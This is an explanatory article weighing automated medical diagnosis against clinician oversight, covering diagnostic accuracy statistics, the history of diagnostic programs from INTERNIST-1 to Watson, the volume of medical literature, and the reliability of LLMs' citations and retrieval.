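# Automated diagnosis and human clinicians: the limits of reading and experience, and the case for human oversight

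## What is claimed for automated diagnosis and for human oversight

Automated diagnosis is the use of a computer system to identify the disease that explains a patient's findings, or to produce a ranked list of possible diseases. Physicians and engineers have worked on it since the late 1950s. For most of that time it stayed in research laboratories, apart from a few narrow uses such as checking retinal photographs for diabetic damage. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, reached the public in late 2022. Anyone with a phone can now describe symptoms to one and get a list of possible causes.

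Physicians disagree about how far automated diagnosis should go. Advocates argue that machines should diagnose because no human can read all the medical literature, remember every disease or see enough patients, whereas machines can. Defenders of human oversight reply that a clinician must stay in charge because a machine's output needs interpreting, some of the evidence is available only at the bedside, and somebody has to answer for mistakes.

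### How a clinician reaches a diagnosis

When a 65-year-old woman has started to get short of breath on her morning walk and feels more tired than usual, the clinician begins with the findings from her account, the examination and her medical record. The clinician uses them to form a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of diseases that could explain them. The list might include heart failure, anaemia, lung disease and narrowed coronary arteries, ranked by how well each one fits and how common it is in women of her age. The clinician then picks tests to distinguish between these diseases, perhaps a blood count and an ultrasound of the heart. A low blood count would move anaemia to the top, but the clinician would then need to find its cause, because anaemia at 65 can come from a slowly bleeding tumour in the bowel. The clinician revises the list and keeps testing until another result would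 no longer change the treatment.

Experienced doctors take shortcuts when they diagnose. NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, written by a medical educator, describes "illness scripts", mental summaries of what a disease looks like, who tends to get it and how it progresses. Doctors recall the script for a familiar pattern almost without thought, which leaves them free to notice a detail that does not fit, such as a recent trip abroad.

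### What the accuracy figures mean

A test for a single disease can miss a sick person or flag a healthy one. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. A third figure, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and so how likely a patient with a positive result is to have it. It also depends on the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the people taking the test.

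Khaberni's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب.. مساعدة أم أخطاء جديدة؟*, an Arabic-language overview of AI in medicine, reports that an autonomous system reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for diabetic eye disease in a prospective trial. An autonomous system's diagnosis takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people at two base rates chosen for illustration.

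| Per 10,000 people | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 872 | 87 |
| Sick and missed | 128 | 13 |
| Healthy and flagged | 837 | 921 |
| Healthy and cleared | 8,163 | 8,979 |
| Positive predictive value | 51% | 9% |

The last row follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

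The system is equally good in both columns, but at the lower base rate about ten out of eleven alarms are false. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, fewer than one in a thousand people flagged by a test of this quality would have it. This matters for the claim that machines can take thousands of rare diseases into account. A system with a long list of rare diseases must also avoid suggesting any of them until the findings outweigh its rarity, or it will send many healthy people for biopsies.

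Differential diagnoses need a different score. Researchers usually compare a system's list with a reference diagnosis, the one the study treats as correct, and count how often that diagnosis comes first or appears anywhere on the list. This count resembles sensitivity but has no counterpart to specificity. A system that lists a frightening but wrong disease next to the right one may score no lower, though a real patient might have to be tested for both.

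### Three kinds of system

The first automated diagnosis systems used hand-written rules. To build one, programmers interview specialists and write their knowledge as rules of the form "if the patient has these findings, this disease becomes more likely by this much". The computer then chains the rules together until it reaches a conclusion. Anyone can inspect the system and see which rule produced which answer, but it contains only what people have entered, so they have to update it by hand as medicine advances.

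Image classifiers learn from images that specialists have labelled as diseased or healthy. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels. The program then gives each new image a score, and the developers choose the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. A classifier is fairly easy to test because it does one job. Medicine@Brown's *Doc in the Machine* recounts how computer scientists at Google and physicians at Aravind Eye Hospital in Madurai built a classifier for diabetic eye disease in India, where most of the people at risk live far from an ophthalmologist.

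LLMs learn to predict the next word. In medical writing, "pneumonia" tends to follow a fever and a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, so a model trained on enough of it will produce "pneumonia" when a user describes both. The educator writing for NDTV considers this essentially the same as fitting a patient to an illness script. An LLM accepts almost any complaint in ordinary words, whereas a retinal classifier accepts only images of retinas. But an LLM can also invent things, and according to Khaberni, the World Health Organization has warned that such models give false, biased or incomplete information in very persuasive language.

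Only the LLM can plausibly be said to have read the literature. A retinal classifier is not trained on papers, and a rule-based system contains only what its specialists happened to have read. An LLM does not retain the papers themselves, and it can look them up only if its makers attach a search tool. Training leaves it with statistical traces of the text, and a finding repeated in a thousand papers will leave a stronger trace than one in a single case report.

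### From Ledley and Lusted to Watson

The field began in 1959, when Robert Ledley, a dentist who had moved into physics and computing, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist, published *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis* in *Science*. They split the physician's reasoning into parts that a computer could help with. They used logic to exclude diseases that could not fit the findings, Bayes' theorem to rank those that remained, and a theory of value to choose a treatment when the diagnosis was still uncertain. They meant the computer as an aid, and thought it might make the physician's work more complicated. Later diagnostic programs and the discipline of medical decision analysis grew out of the paper's methods.

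INTERNIST-1, a 1970s program from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover most of internal medicine. The internist Jack Myers and his colleagues gave each of several hundred diseases a profile that listed its findings, with one number for how strongly each finding suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it. Compiling one profile took weeks of reading, so the program was still limited by how much people could read, though those people were now its builders rather than doctors on the ward. When the group tested INTERNIST-1 on difficult published cases in 1982, it did about as well as the doctors who had treated the patients and worse than the experts who had discussed the cases afterwards. Its makers judged it too unreliable for clinical use and reworked its profiles into Quick Medical Reference, a program that physicians consulted much as they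 would a textbook.

Edward Shortliffe wrote MYCIN as a PhD student in the 1970s to help doctors prescribe antibiotics. It was meant to guess which bacteria were causing an infection from the information a doctor had about the patient, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett recall in *The 'ifs' and 'buts' of AI in healthcare*. In a blinded comparison from 1979, outside specialists rated its prescriptions for meningitis at least as highly as those of the infectious-disease faculty at Stanford University, where Shortliffe worked. But MYCIN never went into routine use. A consultation required typing the case into a separate computer, question by question, and nobody had settled who would be liable for a bad recommendation.

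IBM used the argument from reading to sell Watson, its question-answering system. After Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM promoted it to hospitals as a machine that could read the medical papers doctors had no time for. Its best-known medical product, Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. In practice, it relied heavily on specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, who trained it partly on invented patients. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston abandoned a separate Watson project after spending tens of millions of dollars. In 2018, the news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson for Oncology. IBM eventually discontinued the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

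Watson was not an LLM of today's kind, so its failure is little evidence of how current models perform. But it does weaken the argument that a machine is competent because it has read the literature. A machine may read every paper on a cancer and still need somebody to tell it what to do when the papers disagree or don't cover patients like the one being treated.

### The case for automation

The argument from human limits has a vigorous current advocate in Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University and Harvard Medical School. Blease, in *Could AI Save More Lives Than a Real Doctor?*, condenses her book *Dr. Bot*. She points to a new biomedical article every 39 seconds, to more than 7,000 rare diseases and to doctors who are short of sleep, and sets against them machines that take in publications around the clock. She also made the case for AI doctors in the *Guardian* in August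 2025, in an essay titled *The Big Idea: why we should embrace AI doctors*. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The medical literature exceeds what any clinician can read.
2. There are more diseases than any clinician can remember.
3. A clinician's experience is a small and biased sample of patients.
4. Machines do not have these limits.
5. Therefore machines should diagnose.

The four premises are empirical, and the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. For it to follow, these limits must also cause a good share of wrong diagnoses, and a system without them must do better with real patients. The argument also needs the missing value premise that whoever diagnoses most accurately ought to do the diagnosing, whatever else the patient loses by it.

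Blease cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT 4 was far more likely to diagnose men than women with conditions equally common in both, which gives a reason to doubt that machines escape the problem of biased experience. Training data are also a sample, much larger than one doctor's experience but with biases of their own. Blease would judge doctors and machines by which make fewer mistakes, and she thinks bias is easier to remove from software than from split-second decisions in a crowded clinic. A reviewer of her book in the New Statesman (2025) nevertheless called the idea of replacing doctors dangerous.

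Others reach the same conclusion from test results rather than from human limits. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and health-policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, did so with three co-authors in an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that LLMs already surpass physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. Topol (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, predicting that models will diagnose better than the vast majority of expert clinicians within a couple of years.

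Emanuel and his co-authors go further and argue against keeping a clinician in the loop, that is, requiring a clinician to review an AI output before it affects a patient. "[A]s AI improves, having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care," they wrote, in a passage that Southwick (2026) reproduces in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. They reason that a doctor who corrects a nearly faultless system will find few of its errors and add some of his own. If that holds, the size of the literature hardly matters, because doctors should not correct the machine even if nobody understands why it is better.

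The evidence behind it is less settled than its tone suggests. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as the four authors acknowledge, and Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose. Two of the four also have a financial interest in the outcome. Vinod Khosla invests in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual clinic that Neal Khosla runs. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji raises a more basic problem. Decades of work on hospital quality have taught physicians that better scores on measurable steps of care do not reliably mean healthier patients, and diagnosis is one such step.

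### The case for oversight

The opposing argument also comes down to a few premises:

1. A machine's output needs interpretation before anyone acts on it.
2. Some of the evidence exists only at the bedside.
3. Somebody must be accountable for the decision.
4. Therefore a clinician must stay in charge.

Medical associations make the firmest claims for human oversight. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs before they affect care, and gives the physician final authority over them and final responsibility for the diagnosis. It also allows AI to perform well-defined tasks independently under human accountability, which is hard to reconcile with reviewing every output. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026)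 is less strict about procedure, saying that physicians should help define where human oversight remains essential. It asserts that patients will continue to need discernment and accountability that technology alone cannot supply, but cites no study for this.

Whether a machine's outputs need interpreting, and whether it can get all the evidence available at the bedside, are empirical questions, and the answers may change as systems improve. Robert Wachter, a physician who has argued publicly with Emanuel, concedes in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that AI will probably learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary, a skill that many doctors had thought would stay human.

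The case for human accountability rests on a value judgment, so no accuracy figure could refute it. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School base their whole argument on accountability in a 2026 commentary. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records, but they say the clinician remains responsible for "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows," as quoted in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Their examples concern what to do after the diagnosis, when the textbook treatment may not suit the patient. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, written by a physician, similarly observes that automating diagnosis does not settle whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or even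 wanted.

Accountability alone does not require a clinician to be in charge of every diagnosis, because a manufacturer or hospital could answer for a device without a doctor looking at each case. Parsons and Rodman fill this gap by claiming that a clinician truly owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. Someone could accept all of this and still let a machine make the diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

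The two camps disagree about cases where the doctor thinks the machine's diagnosis is wrong. The World Medical Association would give the doctor the final say, while Emanuel expects the doctor to be mistaken more often than not once the machine is good enough. Wachter defends the doctor by comparison with a hotel doorman, whose employer replaces him with an automatic door and only then discovers what else he did. In a reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler answer that keeping doormen does not cause deaths. Trials could measure how many deaths a doctor's overrides cause or prevent, but not how much accuracy a patient should give up for the other things a doctor does, and patients may well differ on that.

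## How much medical literature there is and how much a clinician needs

Doctors complained about the volume of medical literature long before machines could read it. In 1901 a writer in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) called it "practically out of the question" to follow everything published in even one department of medicine, blaming the money and time a doctor would need to sort the good papers from the bad. Gehanno, Ladner and colleagues (2011), in *How are the different specialties represented in the major journals*, quote the passage and think keeping up has become no easier since.

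To keep up with the medical literature, a clinician has to sort the papers and then read the few that matter. Most of the alarming figures people quote measure the work of sorting.

### Articles and hours

The best-known figure for reading time, 627.5 hours a month, comes from Alper, Hand and colleagues (2004), in *How much effort is needed to keep up with the literature*. They took the journals that five review services for primary care doctors monitored and added a standard list for small medical libraries, which gave them 341 active titles. They counted everything in the March 2002 issues, including letters and editorials, and adjusted for how often each journal came out, which gave 7,287 articles a month. Five primary care physicians then timed themselves assessing fifty randomly chosen articles. They took a little over five minutes an article, or 627.5 hours for a month's output.

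The reading time that Alper and colleagues calculated comes to about 29 hours every weekday, or the work of 3.6 full-time physicians, according to the conversion that Murphy, Fleming and colleagues (2006) quote in *Drug information resources used by nurse practitioners and collaborating physicians*. *Evaluation of the informatician perspective* cites a 2000 survey in which American internists said they read journals for 4.4 hours a week. That is about 3% of the time that Alper and colleagues calculated.

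Alper and colleagues estimated that physicians trained in epidemiology would need 627.5 hours to assess every new article for a clinical reference work, such as DynaMed, which Alper had founded. Boston University's teaching page *Why Practice EBM?* instead presents the figure as the time one family doctor would need to keep up, and misprints the number of articles as 7,827. No family doctor has to repeat that work alone. The estimate is rather encouraging, since it implies that four people could sift these journals for all primary care doctors who read English.

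Trials and systematic reviews are a better measure of new evidence than articles in general. In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on one question and weigh them by a stated method, which should spare other people the reading. *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day* (Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers, 2010) takes its title from its estimate of how many were being published, based on data up to 2007. Thirty years earlier, journals published perhaps 14 trials a day. Bastian and colleagues described their figures as "more illustrative than precise".

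Later counts of systematic reviews are much higher. Hoffmann, Allers and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly 80 systematic reviews were published each day*, examined a random sample of 4,000 records from PubMed, the free index of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine. They estimated that PubMed gained 29,073 systematic reviews in English in 2019 (95% confidence interval 25,445 to 32,702). Lake, Gonzales and Clarke, in *Is epistemonikos the answer to keeping up with systematic reviews?*, found between 41 and 90 a day for 2018, depending on how they searched. Hoffmann and colleagues' own estimate for 2010 is about 14 a day, so a change of method does not explain the rise. Heneghan, in *How many Cochrane reviews are needed?*, put the number of randomised trials in the early 2010s at more than 33,000 a year, or about 90 a day.

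So even the summaries are now too numerous to read, and many overlap. But most trials test treatments, so these counts have little bearing on diagnosis.

Fraser and Dunstan (2010) come closer in *On the impossibility of being expert*, where they count the papers in one diagnostic subspecialty, ultrasound imaging of the heart. They imagined a newcomer who reads five papers an hour, eight hours a day, for 50 weeks a year. The newcomer would need more than 11 years to read the existing papers that mention the technique, and by then researchers would have published another 82,142. Catching up would take nearly 41 years, about the length of a career.

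The calculation is partly a joke, but Fraser and Dunstan also report that controlled trials made up only half a percent of those papers over the previous decade, about 26 a year. The best evidence for a diagnostic strategy comes from randomly assigning patients to different strategies and comparing their outcomes. Only 2.4% of the diagnostic recommendations in the main American heart guidelines had such evidence. A machine that had read all 408,049 papers on the recruit's reading list would face the same gap, because nobody has done the missing studies.

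### Does medical knowledge double every 73 days?

Writers on medical education and AI often repeat that medical knowledge doubles every 73 days. The figure comes from a 2011 article by Peter Densen of the University of Iowa. He put the doubling time at 50 years in 1950 and 3.5 years in 2010, and projected 73 days for 2020.

Tabor writes in *Medical misinformation and "The Bellman's Fallacy" in the Internet Era* that Densen gave no evidence for the 73-day figure. Tabor, a physician who has worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, searched Google in August 2023 for the doubling time of medical information and found twenty relevant results. Nineteen gave the figure as 73 days; fourteen of these credited Densen and five credited nobody. That same year, a review of AI in American health care in the *New England Journal of Medicine* repeated the claim with the wrong date, giving a doubling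 time of less than 75 days for 2010. After Tabor's correction, *The augmented physician*, an article on AI from February 2026, still noted that writers often describe biomedical publications and data as doubling within months.

The PubMed totals show how far off this is. The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE PubMed Production Statistics* give 28,934,389 citations, that is, records of individual papers, at the end of the 2018 fiscal year and 36,555,430 at the end of 2023. If growth is steady, the doubling time follows from the two totals:

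doubling time = years elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(later total ÷ earlier total)

= 5 × 0.693 ÷ ln(36,555,430 ÷ 28,934,389) ≈ 14.8 years

PubMed held 31.6 million citations in 2020 and 33.1 million a year later, an increase of a little under 5%. If the total had doubled every 73 days, it would have doubled five times in that year, growing by a factor of 32 to about a billion.

The fifteen-year figure is approximate, because the library also adds old papers. Its dataset *PubMed total records by publication year* (2022) listed 25 citations for 1800 in the 2018 edition and 387 in the next. Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. *Lipedema research (2000–2025)* cites nine years for the biomedical literature, based on data that end in the early 2010s, and *The Growth and Trends in Cancer‐Induced Cachexia Research* cites 17.3 years for scientific publications as a whole.

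PubMed gained 1,567,478 citations in fiscal 2023, about one every 20 seconds, so Blease's figure of a new article every 39 seconds is, if anything, an underestimate of the rate.

The number of PubMed citations is a poor measure of medical knowledge, though, because PubMed also indexes letters, mouse studies, failed replications and papers that journals later withdrew. *The augmented physician* makes the same distinction, observing that much of the growth is at the edges of medicine, while the main ideas about hypertension, diabetes or acute chest pain stay stable for long stretches of a career.

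How long a conclusion lasts is a better guide to how fast knowledge changes. In a 2007 study, Shojania and colleagues followed 100 systematic reviews and found that it took about five and a half years for new evidence to change the findings in a way that mattered to clinicians. *The relationship between assessment methods and self-directed learning readiness in medical education* reports this result in the same paragraph as the 73-day claim but does not discuss the difference.

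### How few articles a clinician needs

In *What do evidence-based secondary journals tell us*, McKibbon, Wilczynski and Haynes (2004) tried to count the papers worth a clinician's time. Their unit at McMaster University in Canada publishes digests of important studies for clinicians. Six trained staff read all 60,352 articles that 170 core journals published in 2000 and judged their methods against fixed rules.

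The rules were strict. A study of a diagnostic test, for example, had to include people with the disease and people without it. Everyone had to receive both the new test and an accepted standard test, and whoever interpreted one result could not know the other. Many such studies don't meet one of these requirements, which tends to make the test look better than it is.

Only 3,059 original studies and 1,073 reviews passed, some of them under more than one heading. Of these, 152 studies and 47 reviews concerned screening or diagnosis, compared with 1,639 studies and 662 reviews on treatment and prevention. That makes 199 papers on screening or diagnosis in a year, or about four a week across all the specialties the journals covered. If the number that pass has grown in step with the literature since 2000, it has roughly tripled, to about a dozen a week.

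McKibbon and colleagues measure the work of finding such papers by the "number needed to read", the average number of articles someone must read to find one that is sound and clinically useful. In the twenty journals with the most such articles, it was 13 or 14, though it ranged from 1.1 to 36.9 between journals. For all 170 journals it works out at about 15, and for diagnosis alone at about 300.

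The number of articles to read rises steeply for a reader with narrower needs. An internist would have had to read 1,334 articles in *Neurology* to find one important enough for the internal medicine digest. Reading only within one's own specialty doesn't help much either. McKibbon and colleagues cite a study in which obstetricians searched 3,735 articles for figures on oral contraceptives and cancer. Only four of the 27 papers they found with such figures were in obstetrics and gynaecology journals.

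In 2003 W. E. Fabb went further and, in *Keeping up with the medical literature*, called the impossibility of keeping up a myth. He argued that 35 summaries a week, drawn from more than 80 journals, covered nearly everything a family doctor needed, and that looking for more turned up little. He was the webmaster of the service that supplied the summaries. The service had first set the number "somewhat arbitrarily" at three or four a day, and it chose articles partly because patients might have seen them in the news. He estimated that reading them took ten minutes a day or half an hour a week, but ten minutes a day comes to 50 minutes over a five-day week. Still, his claim is compatible with Alper's, because Alper measured how long it takes to sift the literature and Fabb estimated how long it takes to read what somebody else has sifted.

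Doctors who rely on a digest or a favourite journal let others choose what they see. Gehanno and colleagues classified 14,091 articles from four leading general journals and found that psychiatry ranked sixth among the specialties in the *BMJ* but 24th in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The larger weakness of the reply is that the clinicians who chose articles for the McMaster digests left out rare diseases. The filters also excluded case reports, which describe one or a few patients, because a report with no comparison group could not meet the rules for a diagnostic study. Yet new diseases and odd forms of familiar ones are often first described in case reports, and Bastian and colleagues found that journals publish far more of these than of trials or systematic reviews. A doctor who reads only the digests will therefore be well informed about common conditions but poorly prepared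 for uncommon ones. The argument from reading is weak for most patients, but considerably stronger for those whose illness their clinicians have never heard of.

### Looking up an answer

That patient's doctor does not need to have read the right case report if a search will find it. Clinicians have a little under one question an hour that they cannot answer from memory, but in three American studies they left between 45% and 70% of their questions unanswered (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020, *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*).

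Searching helps clinicians answer clinical questions, but many of their answers are still wrong. In *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?*, Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) gave eight clinical scenarios to 44 doctors and 31 specialist nurses in a computer laboratory. The participants answered 29% of the questions correctly from their own knowledge and 50% after using an online retrieval system. They took about six minutes over each question.

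Van der Vegt and colleagues studied how having less time affects clinicians. They asked 109 people in Australia, mostly final-year medical students, to answer sixteen questions unaided and then again with a search engine and a limit of three, six or nine minutes. After each search, the participants rated whether they had had enough time.

| Time pressure reported | Correct unaided | Correct after search | Gain in percentage points |
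|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

Participants under high pressure also changed more right answers to wrong ones. The table probably exaggerates the effect of time itself, since people who fail to find an answer are likely to say they had too little time. But the result fits with doctors' reports that lack of time is the main reason they do not search. In countries that together have about half the world's population, the average primary care consultation lasts less than five minutes.

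The better argument for machines, then, is speed of retrieval. A doctor does not need to have read everything but often cannot spare six minutes to look up an answer, and an LLM can produce one in seconds. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the model arrived at the answer.

### What an LLM retains from the literature

An LLM's training text stops at a fixed date, the training cut-off, and a model without a search tool can't draw on papers published after it. Companies release a model some months after the cut-off, and people use it for months after that. At PubMed's recent pace, a model whose training text ended a year ago lacks about one and a half million papers.

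A model's training cut-off matters less for ordinary diagnosis than it might seem, for the same reason that clinicians can skip most of the literature. If only a few hundred papers a year change how doctors should diagnose, a model that is a year out of date has missed only a few hundred relevant papers. An advocate of automation who considers that gap trivial cannot easily treat unread papers as a grave defect in doctors. The gap becomes serious when something new appears. A model with a cut-off in the autumn of 2019 could not have included COVID-19 in a differential diagnosis.

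Training also reinforces a false claim as much as a true one if both are repeated equally often, and a later cut-off does not fix this. People often repeat claims that nobody has checked, as they did with the 73-day claim. Nineteen of Tabor's twenty search results would have taught a model the false figure. Developers train models further to improve their accuracy, but they cannot correct every such error individually.

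Retracted papers pose the same problem, because a journal may withdraw a study years after other authors have copied its findings. Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to judge the quality of 217 articles that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns, repeating the request thirty times for each. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When the researchers asked whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true, the model answered positively about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o mini was a low-cost model even then, and newer models have since replaced it. But without a search tool, even a better model could not learn of a retraction made after its training cut-off.

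Models also invent references. A citation's names, title, journal, year and page numbers must all be exactly right, but a model that predicts likely text will produce a likely citation whether or not the paper exists. Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders and checked all 176 references. About a fifth were invented, and nearly half of the real ones contained mistakes. The model invented 6% of the references for major depression but close to 30% for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which have been studied much less. If that pattern holds in the rest of medicine, a model's recall of the literature is least reliable for uncommon conditions, where a doctor would most want its help.

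### Retrieval at the time of the question

Developers address most of these problems by adding a search tool. The software turns the clinician's question into a query, searches an index of papers and ranks the results. It then gives the model the best passages along with the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them. The cut-off no longer matters much, because the index can include papers published yesterday. The model should also invent references less often, since it can copy them from the search results. Several companies sell such systems to clinicians. OpenEvidence, one of the most widely used in the United States, has agreements with leading journals for access to their articles.

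The answer can still go wrong at each step. The search may miss the right paper, or rank a weak study above a strong one because its wording is closer to the question. Many papers are behind a paywall, so a system without the publisher's permission has only the abstract, and abstracts can mislead. For example, the abstract of the paper by van der Vegt and colleagues reports a gain from searching of 32% under low time pressure and 6% under high pressure, but the results table gives 28.6 and 10.3 percentage points. A system that retrieved only the abstract would cite a real paper but report figures that the paper's table does not support.

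A model may also cite a real source for a statement that the source does not support. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. A program split each answer into single statements and compared each statement with the sources cited for it, and doctors checked samples of the results. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their own sources. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support. An unsupported statement may still be true, since the model may have learned it correctly in training, but a doctor cannot use the cited source to check it.

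In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low and colleagues, 2025), nine physicians reviewed five systems' answers to 50 clinical questions. They judged 2% to 10% of the answers from general-purpose LLMs to be both relevant and grounded in evidence, compared with 24% for OpenEvidence and 58% for ChatRWD. When no published study answers a question, ChatRWD can run a new analysis on a database of patient records. The researchers worked with the company that makes ChatRWD, so the ranking deserves caution, and all five systems date from 2024. Still, the researchers plausibly attribute ChatRWD's lead to the lack of published studies on many of the questions doctors ask about particular patients.

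The literature is also becoming slightly less trustworthy, partly because of the large language models (LLMs) also used for diagnosis. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, searched nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers for references to studies that do not exist. One paper in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The researchers list careless use of LLMs, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fake studies, as possible causes.

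Invented references are still a small share of the total. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports 4,046 out of 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. The audit covered published papers, so it does not measure how often a chatbot invents a reference when replying to a doctor. But a retrieval system can now find a false reference in a genuine journal and pass it on.

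None of these studies compared clinicians' answers with and without the tool, as Westbrook and colleagues did twenty years ago. Wu and colleagues scored sources and Low and colleagues scored answers, so their percentages can't be compared with the rise from 29% to 50% in Westbrook's study. Hurt and colleagues (2025) came closer to clinical practice by having primary care physicians rate OpenEvidence's answers on five common conditions. The physicians found the answers clear and relevant but thought they had only a modest effect on decisions, mostly confirming what the doctor already planned. Five cases of conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes are a poor test of a tool that should be most useful for unfamiliar ones.

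The time such a tool saves depends on how much the doctor checks. At the pace of Alper's physicians, a doctor would need about twenty minutes to verify a ten-second answer with four references, more than three times as long as Westbrook's clinicians took to search for themselves. A doctor with five minutes per patient will have to trust the answer, open one reference or ignore the tool. Opening one reference is sensible when the answer is surprising or the treatment is dangerous, but it won't catch wrong answers that look right.

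## How many diseases are known and how few one clinician meets

To support the argument from memory, Blease cites a count of more than 7,000 rare diseases. Other counts range from about 6,500 to more than 16,000, mostly because their compilers disagree about what makes two diseases distinct. No doctor will see more than a fraction of the diseases on even the shortest list. But most of those diseases affect very few people, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how often a doctor will fail to recognise one.

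### What the lists count

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals and governments use to record illnesses and causes of death. Its eleventh revision, ICD-11, has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories, according to WHO's *ICD11 Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). These categories are units for statistics that include injuries and symptoms, and one category may cover several rare diseases.

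Orphanet, a European-funded network of 37 countries, listed 6,527 rare diseases in July 2025, each affecting no more than one person in 2,000 (Lucano, 2026, *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*). A disease qualifies if it has a distinct clinical picture and the literature describes it in two unrelated people, or in two relatives with a clear genetic cause. The total excludes 1,084 subtypes and 2,173 broader groups. Only 958 of the diseases have an exactly equivalent ICD-11 code, so hospital statistics miss most of the others.

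Geneticists at Johns Hopkins University maintain Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), a catalogue of genes and genetic conditions. In *Phenotyping patients to characterize disorders and establish disease genes*, Hamosh (2026) reports that it has 28,147 entries, of which over 17,800 describe genes. The rest describe phenotypes, or observable traits, which include cystic fibrosis but also hair colour and sensitivity to the drug warfarin. OMIM's editors give similar conditions separate entries when different genes cause them. They have grouped 5,216 phenotypes into 606 series of such conditions, including one with 23 forms of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder. A doctor who recognises the syndrome can often use a genetic test to identify the form.

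The number of OMIM phenotypes with a known molecular cause has grown quickly. OMIM (2004) listed 1,642 in October 2004. A university course page, *How many diseases are linked to specific genes?* (2026), gives 2,949 for January 2011 and 7,091 for January 2026, an average increase of about 276 a year. Some of the added phenotypes are illnesses that doctors knew before geneticists found the cause.

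The figure of more than 10,000 comes from merging the lists. In *How many rare diseases are there?*, Haendel, Vasilevsky and colleagues (2020) used the Mondo Disease Ontology, a database that matches entries from Orphanet, OMIM and other sources. Mondo's account of the count starts with 21,633 disease terms. The analysts removed 70 that described only a susceptibility, kept those labelled "rare" and added some from an American government list, which left 13,866. They then dropped every term that had a more specific one below it, so they kept tetralogy of Fallot, a heart malformation, but dropped its parent term, congenital heart disease. That left 10,394 terms, though the published paper gives 10,393. Haendel and colleagues, who called the analysis preliminary, found 6,370 of the diseases in three or more sources and 4,023 in only one, which oddly leaves none in exactly two.

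| List | What one entry stands for | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-11 | A category for health statistics | over 17,000 |
| Orphanet, 2025 | A rare disease, without subtypes or groups | 6,527 |
| OMIM, 2026 | A genetic phenotype with a known molecular cause | 7,091 |
| Mondo, 2019 | The most specific term for a rare disease | 10,394 |
| Mondo, current | Any term for a rare human disease, broad or specific | 16,378 |

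The current Mondo total includes parent terms, so the comparable 2019 figure is 13,866. Including subtypes and parent disorders also raises the non-profit RARE-X's count of rare diseases, from 10,867 to 11,792 (Miller, 2022, *List of Rare Diseases Tops 10,000*).

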